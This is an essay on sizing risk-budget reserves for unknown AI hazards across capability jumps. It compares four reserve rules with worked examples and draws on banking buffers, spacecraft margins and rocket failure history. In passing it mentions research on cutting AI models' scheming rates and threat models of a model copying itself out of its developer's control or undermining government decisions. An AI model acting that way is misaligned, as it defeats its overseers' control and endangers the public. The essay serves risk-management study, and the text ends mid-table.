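# Should the reserve for unknown AI hazards grow with each capability jump?

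## What an unknown-hazard reserve is, and four rules for setting its size

An unknown-hazard reserve is the part of an organisation's tolerated risk that it leaves unassigned to allow for dangers nobody has identified. In risk budgeting, a decision-maker sets the highest probability of catastrophe it will accept over some period, then divides that probability among the dangers it knows about. A risk budget can also include a reserve, just as a builder's budget includes a contingency for problems that the drawings don't show.

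Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have used numerical limits on risk since at least the 1980s. In artificial intelligence (AI), such limits are mostly proposals, and the idea of reserving part of a limit for unknown hazards is even more tentative. An AI developer may also release one model that barely differs from the last, and then another that can do far more. Whether the same reserve suits both is partly a question of arithmetic, which requires a few definitions.

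### The target, and what a sum of known hazards leaves out

Safety engineers call a potential source of harm a hazard, and an event that can cause harm a hazardous event. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies these terms to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced available. A hazard class is broader than a hazard and refers to a kind of harmful pathway, such as AI-assisted cyberattack. An attack on one hospital network would be an instance of that class.

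The total risk target, T, is the highest probability of catastrophe from all sources combined that the decision-maker will accept over a stated period. T means little without a definition of catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues cite one from the AI safety literature that starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of Claude's developer, Anthropic, "catastrophic risk" means harm on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A chance of 1 in 10,000 a year might be a strict target if catastrophe means thousands of deaths, but a reckless one if it means human extinction.

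An allocation is the part of T that the decision-maker assigns to one known hazard, one model or one developer. The reserve, U, is the part left unassigned. Suppose the target is 10 units, where one unit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe in a year. A decision-maker who allocates 4 units to cyberattack, 3 to biological weapons and 1 to loss of control over an AI system has 2 in reserve. If analysts then discover a new hazard and estimate its risk at 1 unit, the decision-maker can move 1 unit from the reserve to a new allocation. That leaves 1 unit in reserve, and someone has to decide whether to refill it by cutting the other allocations.

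The assessed risk, r, is the sum of the estimates for every hazard that analysts have found and studied:

r = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Adding probabilities counts a year with two catastrophes twice, so the sum is slightly too high for the hazards on the list. With probabilities near 1 in 100,000, the double-counting is negligible, at about 1 in 10 billion. The serious error is in the other direction, because a hazard missing from the list adds zero to r, whatever its true probability, and one that analysts have badly underestimated adds too little. The missing amount is the unknown risk, u, and true risk is r + u. So r is too low unless analysts have padded their estimates of the known hazards and happened to pad them enough.

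We choose the reserve U to cover the unknown risk u, which nobody can observe directly. The reserve is big enough only if U is at least as large as u. Engineers often express unknown risk as a margin ratio, m, which is unknown risk divided by assessed risk. A ratio of 4 means that true risk is five times the assessed figure.

Unknown risk is also different from residual risk, the risk that remains after safety measures. Feakins and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, cut a model's rate of scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer does not share) from over 10% to under 1%. The scheming that remains is a residual risk. It belongs in an allocation because somebody has measured it, and whoever is responsible for it can accept it or spend more on reducing it, which nobody can do with a hazard that isn't on the list.

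In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a chapter on misalignment, roughly the danger that a model acts in ways its developer would find unethical or clearly objectionable. The chapter works through eight pathways to catastrophe, including a model copying itself out of the company's control and a model undermining decisions inside major governments. Anthropic claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, the blogger thezvi thinks the list is useful but rejects that claim. thezvi argues that a developer's account of how it dealt with eight dangers is weak evidence about a ninth, because it prepared for the eight. They would be good evidence about surprises only if they were a "held out test set", meaning dangers the developer had never specifically planned for. thezvi also finds it odd that cyber risks are not among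 the report's core threat models.

That seems right as a point about sampling, though it does not show that the ninth danger is large. Success against the listed dangers gives very little information about the size of u, so a decision-maker has to base the size of the reserve on something else.

### What a capability jump changes

A capability jump, J, is the increase in ability from a stated earlier model to a new one, on a stated measure. The measure makes a real difference. Anthropic's August report covers an internal system known as Model 2, which the company has no plan to release, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. On one capability index, the AECI, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates with about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored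 62.8%, against 50.3% for the earlier Mythos 5. One of those results looks like a routine update and the other looks like a big step. (thezvi suspects that the index figure is too low.)

The choice of earlier model matters just as much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers compare a new model's risk with different baselines, such as human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. The paper warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each comparison looks harmless while absolute risk climbs. The same thing can happen to J. A developer that always measures from its last release may record four jumps of 1, even though its fourth new model is as far from the starting point as a single jump of 4 would have taken it.

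An incremental release is an update or variant close to a model that the developer has already assessed and operated. A frontier release is a model clearly more capable than any the developer has assessed and operated. For an incremental release, analysts have a list of hazards drawn up for a very similar system, tests they designed for similar abilities, and some months of experience with what users did. For a frontier release, they have the same list and tests, but the new model may have abilities nobody has tried out. If unknown risk rises with the capability jump and the reserve stays fixed, true risk can exceed the target while every figure in the assessment still looks acceptable.

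*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that the thresholds at which developers act should include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Such a margin is effectively a reserve for unknown hazards, but it doesn't follow that it should grow with each capability jump. A developer might study a frontier model so much more thoroughly than an update that most of the extra danger is included in the assessed risk, which the ordinary allocations can cover. Or the reserve might have been large enough for a frontier model from the start.

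### How far AI has come toward numerical budgets

A reserve is a share of a risk target that is held back, so the target has to exist first. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue for setting one in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept, and they give examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

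AI companies did not appear to have limits of this kind in 2024. They had capability thresholds instead, which are abilities that trigger extra safety measures once a model reaches them. Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies keep these and also define risk thresholds. Companies would use the risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable. Connecting the two requires a risk model, which maps the pathways from a model's abilities to harm. Ideally the map would be complete, but they acknowledged that this is extremely difficult, particularly for a general-purpose technology, and suggested starting with a small number of key scenarios.

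A reserve becomes relevant at that step. Suppose a company works backwards from a risk limit of 10 units and sets its capability thresholds so that the risk from five scenarios adds up to 10. Those scenarios then use up the whole limit, leaving no room for hazards the company hasn't identified. To keep total risk within 10, it would have to hold the five scenarios below 10 and keep the difference in reserve.

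The most explicit budget for AI so far is in Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposed system for monitoring deployed AI and adjusting it as risk changes. They split the risk of an AI system into the parts that come from its datasets, its hardware and its models or algorithms, and they give each part a maximum. The total budget is the sum of the three:

B = B(D) + B(H) + B(M)

Risk here means expected harm, the severity of each outcome weighted by its probability, so B is not a limit on the probability of catastrophe. The sum works the same way, but Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the split into three is approximate. The components interact, and the split leaves out other sources of risk, such as deployment context or human oversight, unless they are added as further terms. Keeping each component within its budget therefore guarantees that the whole system stays within B only if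 B also has room for any positive error in the split.

This is nearly an argument for a reserve, but the budget equation divides all of B among the three components and has no fourth term to absorb the error. That error arises because known parts fail to add up, and a harmful pathway that nobody has thought of would be in addition to it. A decision-maker who wanted to cover both could write B = B(D) + B(H) + B(M) + U, and would then have to decide how big to make U.

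Developers' own policies are further from this than the proposals are. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define those thresholds by model capabilities instead of risk estimates, and most did. In February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues reported that acceptance criteria in frontier AI were still mostly capability thresholds, which use what a model can do as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm.

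Two scoring exercises checked whether AI companies put numbers on their risk tolerance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) scored five companies on whether they express their risk tolerance fully quantitatively, as severity multiplied by probability, for most risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta got 0%, and xAI got 50%. Later in 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and most scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The xAI results are hard to reconcile, because the company had scored 71% for defining its tolerance in the earlier exercise. Even there, xAI got credit for a tolerance for separate risks, not for a limit on their total.

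The wording of the policies fits these scores. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* bars the deployment of highly capable models until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Earlier that year, OpenAI (2025) listed potential "unknown unknowns" with cybersecurity and persuasion among the risk categories it evaluated, in an update on its voluntary commitments, but it attached no amount to the category there.

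The standard in Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, is a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. The numbers in the policy apply to capability. For example, one threshold is whether automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress. The policy also has a distinction similar to the one between incremental and frontier releases. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and it adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. A big enough jump therefore brings additional analysis but not a larger numerical margin, because there is no numerical total to take a margin from.

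An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to bring the absolute risk of its own models down to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. The company has since dropped that approach, on the grounds that overall catastrophic risk depends on several developers and that those with the weakest protections would set the pace. T covers all sources together, so a developer working alone can manage only its own allocation. Someone else would have to add up the allocations, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to define the limit.

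The closest thing to a reserve in a developer's practice is an adjustment to a verbal risk rating. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. By thezvi's account, the report's detailed claims supported "very low" for the pathways it covered, but Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased. Raising the rating to allow for what the analysis might have missed is similar to adding a margin. But the ratings have no probabilities attached, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the change corresponds to a margin ratio of a quarter or of ten. As of late 2026, no AI developer is known to publish a numerical target for total risk or to run a numerical reserve.

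### Four rules for the size of the reserve

Whatever the rule, the condition for going ahead is the same. Assessed risk plus the reserve must fit within the target:

r + U ≤ T

The four rules differ in what U depends on. They are simple forms for comparing positions, and none is any AI developer's policy.

Under the **fixed-share rule** the reserve is the same fraction, f, of the target for every release:

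U = fT, so r may be at most (1 − f)T

The decision-maker can set f years ahead and apply it without measuring the new model. Neither r nor J appears in the formula for U.

Under the **additive rule** the reserve is an absolute amount of risk with two parts, a base amount a and a further amount b for each unit of capability jump:

U = a + bJ, so r may be at most T − a − bJ

If b is zero, the reserve is constant, and for a constant target the rule is the same as the fixed-share rule with f = a/T. If b is positive, the reserve takes up the entire target when the jump reaches J = (T − a)/b. The rule permits no release with a larger jump, even if the analysts have found no hazards in it. The additive rule therefore limits the size of jumps, whether or not the person who chose a and b intended it to.

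Under the **multiplicative rule** the reserve is the assessed risk times a margin ratio:

U = mr

Putting this into the condition gives r + mr ≤ T, or r(1 + m) ≤ T, so r may be at most T/(1 + m). A release that uses all the available room then has a reserve of mT/(1 + m). As a share of the target that is

f = m/(1 + m), or the other way round, m = f/(1 − f)

This conversion is useful because people tend to think of reserves as shares, which makes them sound more generous than they are.

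| Share of target held in reserve | Margin ratio it covers | True risk as a multiple of assessed risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |

If assessed risk fills 80% of the risk target, the remaining 20% is a large enough reserve only if unknown risk is at most a quarter of assessed risk. That means the analysts must have captured at least four-fifths of the total risk. The reserve has to be half the target if unknown risk equals assessed risk, and 80% of the target if unknown risk is four times assessed risk.

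The conversion also shows that the fixed-share rule and the multiplicative rule with a constant m are the same test. A fixed share of 50% and a margin ratio of 1 both allow r to go up to T/2, whatever the size of the capability jump. The rules describe releases well inside that limit differently. With a target of 10 and an assessed risk of 1, the fixed-share rule keeps 5 units aside, while the multiplicative rule puts total risk at 2. But both approve and reject the same releases, so someone who prefers a constant multiplier to a fixed share is arguing about how large the share should be.

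The **novelty-weighted rule** drops the constant. The margin ratio depends on a novelty score, N, which measures how far a system departs from what people have operated and understood:

U = m(N) × r, so r may be at most T/(1 + m(N))

The score could be the capability jump alone, or it could combine the jump with other factors, such as a new training method or a new deployment setting. The function m(N) could be smooth or have two or three steps. NASA's margin ratios for new space systems are an engineering precedent for this approach.

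### Two releases under each rule

In this illustrative example, the target is 1 in 10,000 a year, or 10 units of 1 in 100,000. The UK nuclear limit is the same figure, but it concerns the death of a member of the public, so it doesn't justify the target used here. A developer has an incremental release with J = 1 and a frontier release with J = 4, and considers each separately against the whole target. The last two columns show the maximum assessed risk each rule would allow, in units of 1 in 100,000.

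| Rule | Settings | Incremental (J = 1) | Frontier (J = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | f = 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Additive | a = 1, b = 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Multiplicative, constant m | m = 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Novelty-weighted | m = 0.25, then m = 4 | 8 | 2 |

Under the additive rule, the reserve is 1 + 1 = 2 units for the incremental release and 1 + 4 = 5 for the frontier release, which leaves 8 and 5 units. The novelty-weighted rule leaves 10/1.25 = 8 units for the incremental release and 10/5 = 2 for the frontier release.

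Suppose analysts put the frontier release at 4 units. It passes under the fixed share, the additive rule and the constant multiplier, but fails under the novelty-weighted rule. At 6 units, it passes only under the fixed share. An incremental release at 6 units passes under every rule except the constant multiplier, which is the strictest of the four for small updates when m = 1.

If the developer releases the frontier model with 8 units of assessed risk, as the fixed share allows, and the true margin ratio is 4, then the true risk is 40 units, or 4 in 10,000, which is four times the target. If the true ratio is instead 0.25, the fixed share is exactly right, and the novelty-weighted rule would block every frontier release with assessed risk between 2 and 8 units, even though those releases would meet the target.

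These results depend as much on the settings as on the formulas. If a and b are doubled, the additive rule leaves 6 units for the incremental release and none for the frontier one. If the frontier margin ratio is 1 instead of 4, the novelty-weighted rule leaves 8 units for the incremental release and 5 for the frontier one, the same as the additive rule in the table. With two releases and two free settings, one rule can nearly always be made to give the same results as another.

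The differences between the rules are harder to resolve when assessed risk is low. Suppose tests on the frontier model turn up almost nothing and r is 0.5. The reserve is still 2 units under the fixed share and 5 under the additive rule. It is 0.5 under the constant multiplier and only 2 even under the novelty-weighted rule, with its ratio of 4. As r approaches zero, so do both reserves that depend on a multiplier. That is reasonable if a clean assessment means little is left to find, but dangerous if it means the analysts were looking in the wrong places. The choice between adding and multiplying therefore depends on whether unknown risk follows assessed risk.

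For the same reason, a constant multiplier does not reliably increase the reserve after a capability jump. With m = 1, a jump that raises assessed risk, r, from 2 units to 4 also raises the reserve from 2 to 4. But the reserve grows only if r does. If the new model is much more capable and the analysts, using the tests they had for the old one, still assess the risk at 2 units, the reserve stays at 2. The reserve therefore doesn't grow to cover danger the analysts have missed, which is its purpose. A novelty-weighted ratio avoids this problem as long as the novelty score comes from something other than the risk assessment.

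Setting the reserve as a multiple of assessed risk also gives companies more incentive to underestimate that risk. One objection to risk thresholds, listed by Koessler and colleagues, is that they may tempt companies to produce artificially low risk estimates. Under a fixed share or an additive reserve, a company that lowers its estimate by 1 unit lowers its stated total by 1. Under a margin ratio of 4, the same change lowers the total by 5, because the reserve also falls by 4. The temptation would be strongest for frontier releases, where outsiders have the least experience to check the estimate against.

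## The case for keeping the reserve a fixed share

The main practical advantage of a fixed share is that everyone knows the size of the reserve before the model exists. If the reserve is always 50% of the target, a developer that starts training a model today knows how low its assessed risk will have to be and can plan its tests and safeguards accordingly. If the reserve depends on the capability jump, the developer learns its size only after someone measures the finished model. By then, the developer has already paid for training and wants to release a product.

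Bank regulators can give banks advance notice of higher capital requirements. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for how much capital banks need. Its *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* describes a cushion that national authorities raise or lower as their view of risk changes, announcing increases up to 12 months before they take effect. A developer that releases several models a year could never get that much warning if its reserve changed with each one.

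A fixed share is also harder to argue down. When a release is due, nobody has data on the unknown hazards, so people who want to go ahead can always say that the new model isn't so different from the last, and people who are worried can't prove otherwise. Massie and Morris, in *Risk Acceptance Personality Paradigm*, describe a similar dispute in NASA's Constellation programme, which let the estimated risk of each hazard decide how much redundancy a new spacecraft needed. The hardware was one of a kind, so there was no record from which to estimate likelihoods. Some staff saw the unknowns as a serious threat and others as trivial, and the debates were "irresolvable". Massie and Morris suggest starting instead with a flat rule that every catastrophic hazard be "two-failure tolerant", meaning that no two failures together could cause the catastrophe, with no exceptions at that stage.

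Repeated success can also lead people to reduce a safety margin. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett cite the management scholars Starbuck and Milliken, who argued that 24 successful space shuttle flights made NASA so confident that it began fine-tuning the design, and kept doing so until Challenger was lost. A run of AI releases without a disaster could similarly lead people to shrink a reserve that they reconsider at every release. With a fixed share, they would have to change the rule for all releases at once, which is much more conspicuous. A developer would also gain nothing by describing a large capability jump as a small one or splitting it into several releases. It could still skew its estimate of assessed risk, so a fixed share would prevent disputes about the size of the jump but not about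 that estimate.

### What a misread jump does to the reserve

The other main argument is that if the measure of the jump is noisy, a reserve tied to it is noisy too. An example can use the earlier target of 10 units and the same novelty-weighted rule, with a margin ratio of 0.25 for incremental releases and 4 for frontier ones. In this example, a frontier release has a true ratio of 4, but the developer's chosen test makes it look incremental. The table compares the rule's result with that of a fixed 50% share, assuming the release uses all the room it gets.

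| Rule | Reserve | Assessed risk allowed | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty-weighted, jump read correctly | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Novelty-weighted, jump misread | 2 | 8 | 40 |
| Fixed share of 50% | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The misreading cuts the reserve from 8 units to 2, well below the 5 required under the flat rule. The last two rows both miss the target, but the misread release misses it by much more.

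Whether the flat rule is safer depends on how often the developer misreads a frontier release. If the chance of a misreading is q, the average true risk under the novelty-weighted rule is 10(1 − q) + 40q, or 10 + 30q. The fixed share always gives 25, so it is safer on average only if q is above one half, meaning that the developer misreads most of its frontier releases. A fixed share of 80% allows 2 units whatever the test shows, and a single misreading is enough to make the novelty-weighted rule worse than that. A fixed share of 20% is never better for frontier releases, because it reserves as little for all of them as the novelty-weighted rule does for the ones it gets wrong. Noise is therefore a good argument for a flat reserve only if the reserve is large.

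The problem is well documented in banking. Basel's countercyclical buffer varies, usually guided by the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the amount by which lending, relative to the size of the economy, exceeds its long-run trend. *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) compares the US gap as officials would have seen it at the time with the gap calculated from all the later data. The revisions were as large as the gap itself. Corrections to the underlying figures explained little of this, which arose mainly because nobody can place a trend accurately at its latest point without knowing what happens next. In late 2001 and mid-2003, officials following the real-time figures would have required extra capital that the final figures did not justify. Edge and Meisenzahl calculate that this would have been a further drag on the economy after the 2001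 recession.

A capability jump expressed as months of progress ahead of trend would have the same weakness, though a simple difference between two models' scores on one test would not. The two episodes are also false alarms, in which the noisy measure indicated more protection than was needed, whereas the danger in the table is too little protection. A noisy measure can also still be useful. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a defence of the measure, accepts many of the criticisms but finds it a robust single indicator of growing financial vulnerability across many countries and crises.

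The US Federal Reserve has had similar trouble with a buffer it sets partly from an annual stress test, which estimates how much capital large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. The recession changes each year, so the results do too. American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* reported that the projected loss of capital fell from 2.8% to 1.8% in one year. The Federal Reserve (2025) proposed averaging two years of results to smooth out the swings. Then, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026), it voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027 while it overhauled the test. So the Fed, which has far more data than any AI developer, temporarily stopped updating its measured reserve.

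Averaging would be a worse remedy for AI because it would reduce the reserve for releases with large jumps, which need it most. If one release has a jump of 1 and the next a jump of 4, the average is 2.5, and an additive rule with a reserve of 1 + J would set aside 3.5 units for the second model instead of 5.

### Fixed buffers in banking

Basel also has a buffer set at a fixed percentage. Banks must hold common equity, roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, worth at least 4.5% of their assets after weighting for risk. On top of this comes a capital conservation buffer of 2.5%, which absorbs losses in a downturn so that a bank can have a few bad years and stay above the minimum. The Basel Committee describes the rules as simple and intends banks to use the buffer. A bank that has dipped into it can operate as usual but has to keep more of its earnings instead of paying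 them out in dividends and bonuses. The share it must keep rises in steps from 40% near the top of the buffer to 100% near the bottom.

Because the weights reflect risk, a buffer of 2.5% of weighted assets is a fixed share of something like assessed risk. It grows in money terms when a bank takes on assets that the rules count as risky, but not when an asset's weight turns out to be wrong.

Regulators based the 2.5% figure partly on evidence. The Basel Committee's *Calibrating regulatory minimum capital requirements and capital buffers* (2010) looked at 73 large banks in 14 countries from mid-2007 to the end of 2009. Even during that crisis, 53 made money overall before tax. Among the 20 that didn't, the median loss was about 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, the mean was 4.6%, and the worst was 25.7%. Peak losses in earlier crises ran as high as 29.2%, while national stress tests gave average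 losses between 1.2% and 4.0%. These figures probably understate the danger, since governments rescued some banks and the data on buffers cover only survivors. The paper said that no single model could give the right answer and left the choice to judgement. The 2.5% that regulators chose is close to the median loss among banks that lost money and about a tenth of the worst, so they weren't insuring against the worst case.

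Since then, many regulators have moved partway towards standing protection. The countercyclical buffer was meant to be zero much of the time and rise when credit grew too fast. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) reports that by late 2024 at least 17 jurisdictions had adopted or were adopting a positive rate for ordinary times, between 0.5% and 2%. One of their reasons is that systemic risks are hard to identify, so a buffer raised only after a signal may arrive late or be too small. The Bank of England released its buffer after the referendum on EU membership and again in the Covid-19 pandemic, and it could not have anticipated either event and built up capital for it.

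The Bank of England's standing capital buffer for banks is probably the best precedent for a reserve held without first measuring the risk. But the standing rate is 2%, and the Bank's own analysis suggests that British banks would have needed 3.5% to 5% in 2007. The Bank expects to raise the rate above 2% when risks look elevated. Like the additive rule, this combines a fixed base with a variable part, so the banks' experience supports having a floor under the reserve much more than keeping the whole reserve constant.

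### Flat margins in spacecraft design

Spacecraft engineers use flat margins for mass and power. The European Space Agency's rules for early mission studies, *Margin philosophy for science assessment studies* (2012), require adding 20% to the estimated mass of the whole spacecraft without its fuel. This margin protects against the runaway growth that *Resource Management and Contingencies in Aerospace Concurrent Engineering* describes, in which one subsystem gets heavier because another did, and so on through the design until a margin absorbs the increase.

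The 20% figure looks like a convention, because ESA bases its rules on earlier studies and existing standards and gives no statistical derivation for it. ESA (2016) used 20% again in a later policy for CubeSats, which are small standardised satellites. The convention may still be sensible if engineers have found over decades that it works, but it is weak evidence that 20% would be right for anything else.

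ESA's total margin does vary with novelty, because engineers add a margin to each piece of equipment before ESA applies the 20%. These equipment margins are at least 5% for an off-the-shelf item, 10% for one that needs minor changes and 20% for a new design. A new part with an estimated mass of 100 kg therefore counts as 100 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 144 kg, a total allowance of 44%. An off-the-shelf part of the same mass counts as 100 × 1.05 × 1.2 = 126 kg, a total allowance of 26%.

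Danger is also harder to check than mass. Engineers can weigh a finished part and see how much of the margin it has used. Benjamin and colleagues note that cost overruns similarly show up while a programme is running, but the probability of losing a new vehicle can only be inferred from models. They also observe that space, nuclear reactor and nuclear weapons programmes routinely required margins on quantities such as cost and mass, but not on calculated accident probabilities. A reserve for unknown AI hazards would therefore cover a quantity that engineers can't check, unlike the best-established flat margins.

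### Setting the share for the worst case

The obvious objection to any fixed share is that it has to suit very different releases. Benjamin and colleagues suggest margin ratios for space systems that range from zero, for a system with at least 125 cycles of operation and a risk that has levelled off, to 9, for new technology built in extreme haste with safety a low priority. About 4 is typical for a complex system with little or no operating history. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar range. If it does, a release that uses all its room under a target of 10 units would have the true risk shown in the next table.

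| Fixed share | Assessed risk allowed | True ratio 0.25 | True ratio 1 | True ratio 4 | True ratio 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 10 | 16 | 40 | 80 |
| 50% | 5 | 6.25 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 80% | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

A share of 20% is exactly right for a small update with a ratio of 0.25, but it lets the most novel release reach eight times the target. A share of 90% keeps every release in the table within the target, though it limits the small update to 1 unit of assessed risk when 8 would have been safe.

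Defenders of the fixed share can reply that the delays are worth accepting because catastrophes are much worse. If nobody can tell reliably which release is the dangerous one, it makes sense to treat every release as dangerous. Raising the share from 80%, which covers a ratio of 4, to 90%, which covers a ratio of 9, halves the room for known hazards, from 2 units to 1.

A larger reserve may restrict developers less than it seems to, because it blocks only the updates that would have needed the reserved room. If routine updates have an assessed risk of 0.5 units, a 90% reserve blocks none of them. But the developer has to show that the risk is that low. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 a year is much harder than showing that it is below 8 in 100,000, and estimates of AI risk are already unreliable.

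Sizing the reserve for the worst case also weakens the claim that a fixed share needs no estimate of novelty. Nobody has to estimate novelty for each release, but whoever picks the share has to estimate how bad the most novel release could ever be. The ratio could be higher than 9, since Benjamin and colleagues mention other work that suggests larger factors. A ratio of 19 would take 95% of the target and leave half as much room as a ratio of 9.

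A very large flat reserve can even block safety improvements. Suppose a model passes the 90% rule at 0.8 units, and analysts later find a hazard that raises its assessed risk to 3. An update that cuts the risk to 2 would make the model safer, but it fails the rule because 2 is still above the limit of 1. The Basel approach suggests letting developers draw on the reserve when they discover a hazard, and restricting what they can do until they have rebuilt it. For example, they could release fixes but not new capabilities.

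Massie and Morris limit the burden differently. They warn that a system with too much margin stops doing its job, and they treat their flat rule as only a starting point. Designers can drop from two-failure tolerance to one, and then perhaps to none, as tests show that the controls work. In AI, that would mean a 90% reserve for a new model and a smaller one for an update that has been tested and operated for months. This keeps much of the fixed share's appeal, because the starting figure is public and developers have to earn any reduction. But the reserve would then depend on how well people understood the system, which is the principle behind the novelty-weighted rule.

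## The case for a reserve that grows with novelty

New machines fail much more often than established ones, partly because of problems their designers missed or thought were minor. If the same is true of AI models, a reserve that suits a familiar model is too small for a new one. The reserve for a new model should then start large and shrink as people gain experience with it.

Rockets have failed more often in their early launches. Benjamin and colleagues compiled the launches of 19 rocket families between 1957 and 1999. Among the 15 families that flew at least five times, 21 of the first 75 launches (five per family) failed, or 28%. Across all 19 families, 251 of 3,665 launches failed, or about 7%.

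The early failure rate was about four times the overall rate, but the margin ratio is lower because some early failures came from dangers that engineers already knew about and later reduced. In the three families that Benjamin and colleagues studied closely, the risk from known causes was 1.6 to 2 times as high at the start as after the rocket matured. If the same was true of the average family, known causes explain 11 to 14 of the 28 percentage points. The other 14 to 17 points would be unknown risk, which gives a margin ratio of roughly 1 to 1.6.

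The families also varied a lot. Atlas and the Soviet Soyuz family each failed on three of their first five launches, while the space shuttle had no failures in its first five. That clean start was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. In hindsight, the chance of losing the crew on its first flight was about 1 in 12, and a vehicle with that risk on every flight would get through five without a loss about 65% of the time.

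### How to estimate a risk that nobody knew about

The figure of 1 in 12 comes from a risk model that NASA built after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The model uses probabilistic risk assessment, which adds up the probabilities of all the accidents that analysts can describe. Other researchers had used the model to work out how dangerous each earlier flight had been, given what NASA had learned since. Benjamin and colleagues repeated the calculation as if the Challenger and Columbia accidents had never happened, giving their causes (a booster failure and debris striking the spacecraft during ascent) the much lower probabilities of the later programme. The difference between the two results is an estimate of the unknown risk.

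Just before the 25th flight, which ended in the loss of Challenger, the true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time, a margin ratio of 4. Before the 87th flight, the true risk was about three times the assessed figure, a ratio of 2. Both calculations leave out any hazards that nobody ever found.

Engineers had known about both fatal hazards, the rubber booster seals that could fail in the cold and the fuel-tank foam that could damage the spacecraft, but they badly underestimated the danger. So most of the shuttle's "unknown" risk came from hazards already on the list. An AI developer could similarly name every important hazard and still need a large reserve.

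A ratio of 4 also depends on a much better assessment than NASA had when the shuttle first flew. In 1982, consultants using engineering judgement put the risk of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The true risk was 1 in 12, roughly 80 to 800 times higher. A year later, an analysis that made more use of failure data gave 1 in 35, about a third of the true risk. The ratio therefore depended far more on the quality of the assessment than on the shuttle itself.

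Most of the older rockets had no risk assessment to rerun, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the unknown risk from each rocket's failures over time. For early flights of the Soyuz family, they estimated that total risk was about ten times the risk from known causes. The ratio was about three for Atlas and about one for Delta. They calculated each initial failure rate from the number of launches it took to reach ten failures. Atlas reached ten in 19 launches, a failure rate of 53%. Other researchers have used different methods on the same launches and reached both higher and lower estimates, so the ratios are rough.

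Nuclear power shows a similar pattern, though with far fewer accidents. A major US study in 1975 put the chance of a reactor core melting at 1 in 20,000 per year of operation. By the end of 2012, three such accidents had occurred worldwide in 15,080 reactor-years, about four times the predicted rate. Two of them, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, when the rate was ten times the prediction. Both involved causes that the risk analyses had left out, such as poor control-room instruments at Three Mile Island. With only two or three accidents, either multiple could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

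### The margin ratios and their conditions

Benjamin and colleagues used these cases to draw up a table of suggested margin ratios, condensed here. "New technology" includes existing technology that engineers have combined in a new way or scaled up beyond their experience.

| Margin ratio | Technology | Time pressure | Priorities and management | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk levelled off | Not specified | Not specified | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz after 125 flights |
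| About 1 | Not significantly new | Mild at most | Safety first, inclusive | Delta, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | New | Moderate | Cost and schedule at least equal to safety, tending to be hierarchical | Atlas, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | New | Significant | Safety first, inclusive | Shuttle, first 75 flights, had it had the improvements NASA made after Columbia |
| About 4 | New | Significant | Cost or schedule at least equal to safety, tending to be hierarchical | Shuttle, first 75 flights |
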